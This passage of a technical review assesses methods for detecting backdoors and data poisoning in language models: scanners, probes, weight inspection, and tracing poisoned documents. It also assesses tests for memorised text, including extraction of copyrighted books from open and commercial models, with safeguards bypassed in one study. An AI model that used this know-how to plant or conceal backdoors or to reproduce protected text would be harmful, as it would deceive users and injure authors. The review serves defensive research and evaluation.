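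| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The lead of Microsoft's scanner over BAIT is less secure. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the groups have 6, 12 and 12. If the rates also count one clean model per group that BAIT correctly left unflagged, BAIT equalled Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama. The comparison also omits false-alarm rates for ICLScan and BAIT, which matter because a scanner could detect every backdoor by flagging every model.

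### What an alarm is worth

A test that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is 20.6%.

Suppose a model library scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. With a detection rate of 88%, the scanner finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models. With a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 0.4% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were really 1%, about 8% would have one, and at 0.1% nearly half would. To show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

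The same scanner is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If other evidence puts the probability of a backdoor at 50%, an alarm raises it to about 81%, even with the 20.6% false-alarm rate. An investigator who reports an alarm should therefore also report what led to the scan.

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also reports a candidate trigger, which the tester can check. One of the clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. A tester could try such a phrase with a few hundred new questions and, as a negative control, on unrelated models. If the models all respond in the same way, the phrase is probably just steering the conversation rather than triggering planted behaviour.

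The clean models in such a test also need to resemble the models under suspicion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a different detector, which examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its published false-alarm rate was based only on models trained with one recipe. When the researchers added clean models trained with smaller weight adjustments at each step, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models before computing the scores removed both false alarms. However, zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a rate of up to 39% by the same calculation.

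### Backdoors planted in pre-training

The biggest gap in the evidence for Microsoft's scanner is that all 47 models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. Models tend to memorise fine-tuning data more readily than pre-training data, and for the fixed-output task half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger. The scanner's opening prompt also relies on chat formatting, which works because the same formatting preceded the poisoned examples in training. A poisoned web page has no such formatting in front of it. A tester could instead prompt with only the marker that begins a text. This was enough for one of the two downloaded models, but that model had also learned its backdoor in fine-tuning.

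*Gaperon* (2025) describes a closer test bed, a family of French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pre-training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. Each trigger appears in 25,600 samples scattered through the corpus, and the models were trained on each sample once.

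The triggers worked 90–91% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% of the time in the other two, on 1,000 documents newer than the training data. The developers released the models partly so that others could use them to develop detection methods. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any backdoor scanner, including Microsoft's and BAIT, on these models.

Microsoft's scanner might well fail on Gaperon even if it found the Latin trigger words. With the trigger in place, the model would answer the 24 test questions in French, but its answers would be hardly more alike than before, so the fixed-output check would probably pass the model. A check on the language of the answers would catch the change, if the tester thought to run one. BAIT would have the same difficulty, because the backdoor has no fixed sentence to find.

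In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined how these backdoors work inside the models. They ran each model on a text containing a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one attention head (a small component that moves information between tokens) with its output for the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head and identified the ten with the largest effect. They then identified the ten heads that mattered most when the text was actually in French or German and contained no trigger.

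The two sets of heads overlapped heavily. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two sets, was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Two sets of ten heads with five in common would have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The triggers therefore work largely through components that the models already use to choose a language.

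Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors looking for abnormal internal activity may miss pre-training backdoors. That is plausible, but they studied only language switching. They also did not test whether Gaperon shows the attention pattern that Microsoft's scanner uses, and a model could recognise a trigger in isolation and still use ordinary components to switch languages. Hu and colleagues planted agentic backdoors that survived clean post-training. These would be a harder test than Gaperon because the behaviour is harmful and the trigger can be an ordinary file path.

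### A public benchmark

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoored models they have made themselves, so reported detection rates are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes this criticism and sets up a shared test of seven methods on five backdoored models, two of which respond to a topic rather than a trigger string. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for a benchmark, and their published results cover six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* (2026), apparently the full paper on that benchmark, releases the models and the evaluation code.

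Unlike Microsoft's scanner, which is meant to work without this knowledge, the tests by Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the attack's aim, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests. The trigger was still hard to find. They first tried about 12,000 tokens from the vocabulary, one by one. The planted trigger often ranked high, but so did many other tokens, because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one model the trigger ranked in the middle. A standard search method that adjusts a prompt to produce a chosen behaviour found many prompts that worked, but never the planted trigger. The best method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

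Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. They say every model is full of harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which a scanner cannot distinguish from a backdoor. They also say a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

The first reason is strong, and it explains why Microsoft's team had to decide which changes in behaviour would count. The second is overstated. Microsoft's scanner found traces of 36 backdoors without being given a trigger, and the benchmark's models showed side effects, with scores on a truthfulness test shifting by −7.5 to +10 points. But detecting those shifts required a matched model fine-tuned without the poison, which a real tester would rarely have.

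### Reading the model's internal activity

Some tests examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the backdoor's trigger.

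A probe doesn't solve the tester's problem, because it can't detect anything until the model receives the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. A probe could be more useful to a deployer, who could run it continuously while people use the model, since an attacker must eventually supply the trigger. The deployer would need access to the model's activations, and a probe that worked on small experimental models might not work on the deployed one.

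Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal without the exact trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and add up the differences over all layers l:

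s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖

Here h_l(x) denotes the activations at layer l for prompt x. A large difference means the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce larger differences, so the tester can look for clues to the trigger in the prompts with the largest differences.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7, on a version of the measure that compares only the direction of the activations. The signal was much weaker for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, where trigger prompts scored 7 and near misses 3.7. The pool of 518 prompt groups included a few that the researchers chose because they were close to the triggers. They argue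 that any large collection would include such prompts. That is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the memorisation step of Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their method doesn't depend on memorisation, but it needs a clean public model to start from. If the public model and the suspect learned from the same poisoned web pages, the copy could start out with the same backdoor, and the difference might disappear.

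### Inspecting the weights

Someone with access to a finished model can plant a backdoor without any poisoned data, so an investigator should rule this out. In a later Microsoft paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that had almost no effect on the model's normal output. They then asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time and with no original for comparison.

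GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the models that Zeng and colleagues had edited and only one of the 103 unedited models, but it reached no verdict on the other 102. Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and cleared 96 of the unedited ones, but it also cleared 47 edited ones.

Zeng and colleagues also built a statistical detector from five measurements of the weights in a model's last layer. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The edited models were variants of the same three base models the detector was trained on, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar model. If one model in 1,000 were edited, a 9.7% false-alarm rate would again mean that fewer than 1% of flagged models had actually been edited.

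The detector is also unlikely to find poisoned training data, because training makes small changes to a great many weights, whereas the edit makes large changes to a few neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft article from the same week, deals with poisoned datasets, but in post-training.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Microsoft blog post in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. This comparison is useful to a tester who suspects that someone changed a model after its release, but it can't reveal poisoning in pre-training, because the original weights would already contain the backdoor.

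### Poison without a trigger

Searching for a trigger won't detect poison that works without one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about models that learn to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) confirms it with a scanner that reconstructs triggers and, like Microsoft's, samples a model under 510 settings. On a publicly released model with a real trigger, the scanner ranked that trigger first. It flagged none of the 18 models with a planted bias and no trigger, and their median detection score was slightly lower than that of the clean models.

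In the failed scans, the text leaked by all 18 models still contained fragments of the biased content. A tester who looked only at the scanner's verdict would have missed them. Reading the leaked text is slow and gives no clear threshold for raising an alarm, but it may be the only part of such a scan that can reveal poisoning without a trigger.

Standard tests can reveal little about planted medical misinformation. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training corpus, with false medical articles written by a language model. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make the models produce harmful medical statements more often. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is one million tokens, or about 2,000 articles.

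The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks developers routinely use for medical models. A likely reason is that these benchmarks are mostly exam questions with fixed answers, and few of the questions cover the false claims. A model can pick the right option in an exam and still repeat a false claim about vaccines when it writes advice.

Alber and colleagues did better by checking the models' statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer, identifies the relation stated between them, and flags any relation that is not in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was wrong.

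The program checks only what a model writes, so it doesn't distinguish between false statements caused by poisoned data, honest mistakes in the corpus and the model's own invention. It will also flag a true finding that is too new to be in the graph. A deployer can use it to keep false advice from reaching patients without knowing the source of that advice. To use it as evidence of poisoning, an investigator would have to show that the flagged claims cluster around particular topics, that comparable models make them less often, and that matching documents were available when the developer collected the corpus.

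## Testing a model for text it has memorised

A tester looking for memorised text, unlike someone searching for a backdoor, usually knows what to look for, because the complaint names a novel, a news article or a page of personal details. The tester can give the model the beginning of a passage and see whether it supplies the rest, but judging what a match proves is harder.

### The standard test and its probabilistic version

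In the standard test, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training data, gives the model the first 50 (about 37 English words), and has it write 50 more, choosing the most probable token at each step. If the new tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. The test suits base models. A chatbot tends to answer the passage instead of continuing it, so the test can miss text it has memorised.

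A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how often the model would produce the passage in normal use. Most products choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text each time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B always chose the most probable token, its continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test did not count the passage as memorised. If the model instead sampled each token from the 40 most probable, it would produce the exact passage 14.3% of the time.

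The probabilistic version of the test measures that rate by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 correct tokens:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) · p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) · … · p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

The tester can get every factor in the product by running the model once over all 100 tokens, without generating any text. This requires the model's token probabilities. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but commercial services rarely reveal them.

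The probability that a model reproduces a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. If each is 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each is 0.99, the passage has a probability of about 61%. To reproduce the passage often, the model must therefore give nearly every token a probability close to 1. It rarely does so with ordinary prose, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

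If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of reproducing a passage on each attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. A report that a model "can" reproduce a passage should therefore give the number of attempts. The formula also assumes the same prompt every time, so users who never type the opening of the passage do not count towards that number.

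### Near-verbatim matches

A model may reproduce a passage with a comma missing or one word changed, and an exact-match test misses this. Testers can allow for small differences by setting a maximum edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. A common limit is five edits in 50 tokens. The probability of a near-verbatim match is then the sum of the probabilities of all versions within that limit. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact passage had a probability of 14.31%, and two close variants had probabilities of 14.77% and 6.71%. The total is 35.8%, two and a half times the exact rate, and other close variants may add to it.

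Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. The tester could sample many continuations and count the close ones, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.001 would take about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within the limit on replaced tokens. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It can miss close variants but never counts a wrong one, so the sum is a lower bound on the total probability.

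Counting near-exact matches as well as exact ones can greatly increase the amount of memorised text a test finds. In a test on Wikipedia passages, 1.42% could be extracted word for word from OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, and 2.57% could be extracted nearly word for word. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but a chance of over 85% of appearing with small changes. One possible cause is that the tester's copy of a text differs by a character or two from the copy in the corpus, so testing more than one edition can help.

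### When a match is valid evidence

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) sets out what a tester must show before saying that a passage a model reproduces was extracted from its training data. The central requirement is that the model gives the passage a higher probability than it gives similar text it cannot have seen, because any unseen text it can reproduce must be predictable for some reason other than memorisation.

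A model can reproduce text it hasn't memorised if the prompt leaks the answer. If a tester gives a chatbot a sentence from a novel and asks it to repeat the sentence, it will do so whether or not the novel was in its training data. In one experiment, OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated training text and unseen text at the same rate. Other leaks are harder to notice. One published method searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text but still makes the model produce it, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. They then used it to get the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, although it may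 well have.

A model can also reproduce a passage it hasn't memorised if the passage is short enough. The team gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate estimated from the unseen passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not due to memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that had a near-copy in the training data.

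Testing longer passages also finds more memorisation, although the model reproduces fewer of them. The team used probabilities to compare 50-token and ten-token passages, setting the threshold for each length so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. After subtracting these false positives, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the ten-token ones. Unseen ten-token passages are often so predictable that a memorised one stands out only if the model gives it a probability close to 1.

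The unseen passages are the negative control, and they should match the suspect text in source, format and length. The tester must also run exactly the same procedure on both, including any allowance for near-verbatim matches. With N control passages, the strength of the evidence for a suspect passage is

p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If a passage outscores all 999 controls, p̂ is 1/1,000. An unseen passage of the same kind would have a 0.1% chance of doing this. That 0.1% chance applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checked 10,000 passages at this level would expect about ten false alarms even if the model had seen none of them.

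A single book needs a different control, because there is no population of similar books to sample from. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* pairs four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. The control for *The Hunger Games* was its 2025 prequel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The team removed some passages from the prequel because they quote Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. The threshold for each pair was the probability of the most probable passage left in the control book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

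These thresholds are less reliable than the Wikipedia result. Each is the highest score in one control book, has no known false-positive rate, and applies only to prompts of the same length. An earlier study of books, described below, used prompts of at least 200 tokens and found a passage in another unseen novel that reached a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which would have passed all of these thresholds.

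A model may also have memorised text that no one could realistically extract. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with small changes. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the control threshold and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. An investigator should report how much text the weights contain separately from how much a user could extract.

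### Whole books in open-weight models

Averages over a training corpus are a poor guide to any particular work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The team picked half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books connected with the authors suing Meta, so the results are not typical of the collection as a whole.

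The team ran the probabilistic test every ten characters through each book, which came to about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one passage whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold. At a 1% threshold, a tester would need about 100 attempts, on average, to get each passage.

| Book and model | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
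|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| The same book, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| The same book, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on Books3. When the team sampled passages at random from the whole collection, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of them, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average therefore doesn't show that a model has not memorised a particular book. The *Harry Potter* result is also not evidence about other books. No model had memorised more than a trace of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, even with the threshold lowered to 0.1%.

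High coverage means someone who already has the book can recover it in pieces, by supplying 50 tokens and getting the next 50. It doesn't show that the model could reproduce the book unaided. The team tested this separately by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

The negative controls support these results. On novels published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, the test found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely quoted passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those lines were probably in its training data from other sources. Extraction can therefore show that a model has memorised a passage without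 showing which copy it learned from.

Longer prompts revealed more memorised text, as in earlier studies. But when the team tried prompts of up to 800 tokens on a few books, the gains diminished, and some sections could not be extracted at any length tested.

### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers hide the token probabilities and add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Eleven of the 13 were in copyright in the United States.

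For each book, the researchers gave the model a short piece of the opening and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached an ending or used up a fixed number of requests. They had to bypass safeguards to get the first reply from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They then compared the output with the book and counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the right order, allowing small gaps. The usual minimum is about 37 words. Because the prompts contained only a short piece of the book's opening, the model could not have copied matches this long from them.

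The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

This book was an exception, as most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are in the public domain. But a small share of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700.

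The table doesn't show which model memorised the most, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue past the first chapter, and the team recovered more when they started again at each chapter. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events but no matching passage long enough to count, so it scored zero. The measure excludes close imitation of this kind, which a court might still consider.

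As a negative control, the team used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening, but they also couldn't continue that of *The Duchess War*, published in 2012. This weakens the control, because failure at this step doesn't distinguish an unseen book from one that a model has seen but not memorised. The control also didn't test for false matches, because it never reached the stage where the team counted matching passages. False matches are very unlikely when passages must be at least 100 words long, but a method that counted shorter passages would need a better control.

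The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before making the results public. When that period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper appeared in January 2026.

### The dispute over "Alignment Whack-a-Mole"

A larger claim appeared two months later, and lawyers and researchers now disagree about how much of it is correct. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. The paper's abstract on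 the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the 85–90% figure.

To get the figure, the team divided each of 81 books into excerpts of 300–500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the events in order. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of every excerpt from its summary. The team searched these outputs for runs of at least five consecutive words that also appeared anywhere in the book. After removing five-word sequences already in the prompt, they counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any remaining run. Average coverage was 48.5% when the fine-tuning books were by a different author and 35.2% when they were by the same author.

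Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. He published the note in September because people involved in actual or planned copyright lawsuits were asking him about citing the paper by Liu and colleagues. Cooper is not a neutral party, since he co-authored all the other extraction studies in this section, including those that propose competing measures of coverage, but his objections can be compared with the paper's own numbers. The available version of the paper differs from the one he quotes and contains analyses that bear on each of his main objections, although it does not cite his note. Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to him directly.

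His first objection is to the five-word minimum. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel, and with 100 outputs per excerpt the models have many chances to write it. Cooper also complained that the paper did not say how long the matches were. The version with the added analyses does:

| Longest match covering the word | Fine-tuned on another author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
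|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These numbers support Cooper. In the first column, only 11.7% of the covered words belong to matches of 20 words or more. Since average coverage is 48.5%, those matches make up roughly 5.7% of a book, and matches of 50 words or more make up about 2.7%. The usual minimum of 37 words would give a figure between the two, far below 48.5%.

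Here too, individual books differ widely from the average. GPT-4o produced 68.9% of *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* and 43.6% of *Twilight*. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 41.6% of *Sapiens*. These figures are well below 85–90%, but if each match comes from a single output, they are strong evidence of extensive memorisation even by Cooper's standard.

Cooper also objects that the summaries may leak the text. Suppose a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. Removing five-word sequences that appear in the prompt would not catch this, because the model has rearranged the words. The risk was greater for GPT-4o because it was instructed to use every sentence of the summary in order.

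Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that overlapped more with their excerpts led to more extraction. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, they found almost no correlation, with every coefficient within 0.09 of zero. Because they measured extraction by the longest match for each excerpt, this is good evidence that leaks from the summaries do not explain the long passages, though Cooper never claimed they did. It doesn't show how many of the five-word matches came from the summaries.

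The remaining objection is that the paper lacks a suitable negative control. It includes two controls that estimate chance overlap. Coverage averaged 0.9% between two unrelated books, and 11.1% between a book and a model's outputs for an unrelated book. The second figure is nearly a third of the 35.2% average for same-author fine-tuning. It is also probably too low a baseline, because the summaries in that control described the unrelated book and so could not leak text from the book being compared.

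Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, as Cooper notes, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. The team concludes that fine-tuning on real books reactivates memorised text and fine-tuning on artificial stories does not. That may be true, but the experiment changed only the fine-tuning data. The right control would run the whole process, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained, and report the coverage. Any coverage of those books would be a false positive, because the models could not have memorised them.

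Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, because no model could assemble 200 consecutive words of a book from a summary by luck, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of undiscovered memorisation. In another of the paper's experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version had coverage of only 10.5–24.5%, not far above the chance level, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised its coverage to 49.7–80.3%. The coverage figures have the weaknesses described above, but the increase suggests that a chatbot can fail an extraction test because of its training after pre-training, even though the text is still in its weights.

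Cooper argues that the outputs could not replace the books. The matches are scattered through about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a reader would need the book to write the summaries, find the matches and put them in order. He estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 for the 81 books, or about $140 per book.

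## Finding the responsible documents when the corpus is available

A developer that has kept its corpus can search it for the documents behind a fault, but poisoned documents are too rare to find by running a poison detector over every document. Suppose a corpus of 5 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, which Souly and colleagues found was enough for a simple backdoor. A detector that catches all 250 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents would flag about 5 million clean documents, so only one flagged document in 20,000 would be poisoned. Reading them at one a minute would take a person about 40 working years. For at least half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 20 million.

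The search has to start from what the model did. If a model writes gibberish after a certain phrase, the investigator first looks for documents that contain the phrase. If there are 10,000 of them, a detector that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would raise only about ten false alarms. Slower methods become practical once a quick search has cut billions of documents to thousands.

### Searching for the text

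With an index, a program can find a phrase among trillions of tokens in seconds. A common kind of index is the suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps.

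*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool built on such an index. It covers all 3.2 billion documents used to train the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including those from the later stages of training. OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of tokens in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest tokens, about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It ranks these documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. For most pre-training documents, the user can also see the web address the text came from.

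OLMoTrace is meant for curious users, and an investigator would do better to query the index directly. The tool splits matches at full stops and line breaks, and if a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, it shows ten at random. If 250 poisoned documents shared a phrase, OLMoTrace would show only a few of them, whereas a direct query can count and locate every occurrence.

Exact search fails when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* does well on very short pieces of code, but no longer ranks the true source first when someone has renamed the variables in a longer piece. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many other files also contain.

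Searching by meaning can get around this. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that complete programmers' code. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in a bad completion and picks out the code responsible. A second program retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, judged by both what the code does and how it is written. The language model then checks each file for the same unsafe behaviour.

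In most of the tests, the team hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in a fine-tuning set. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight kinds of attack, at a cost of about $0.33 per bad completion. After the team removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. But in one test CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. Although this was a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, which is still far fewer than the billions of documents in a pre-training corpus.

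### Why a match may not be the cause

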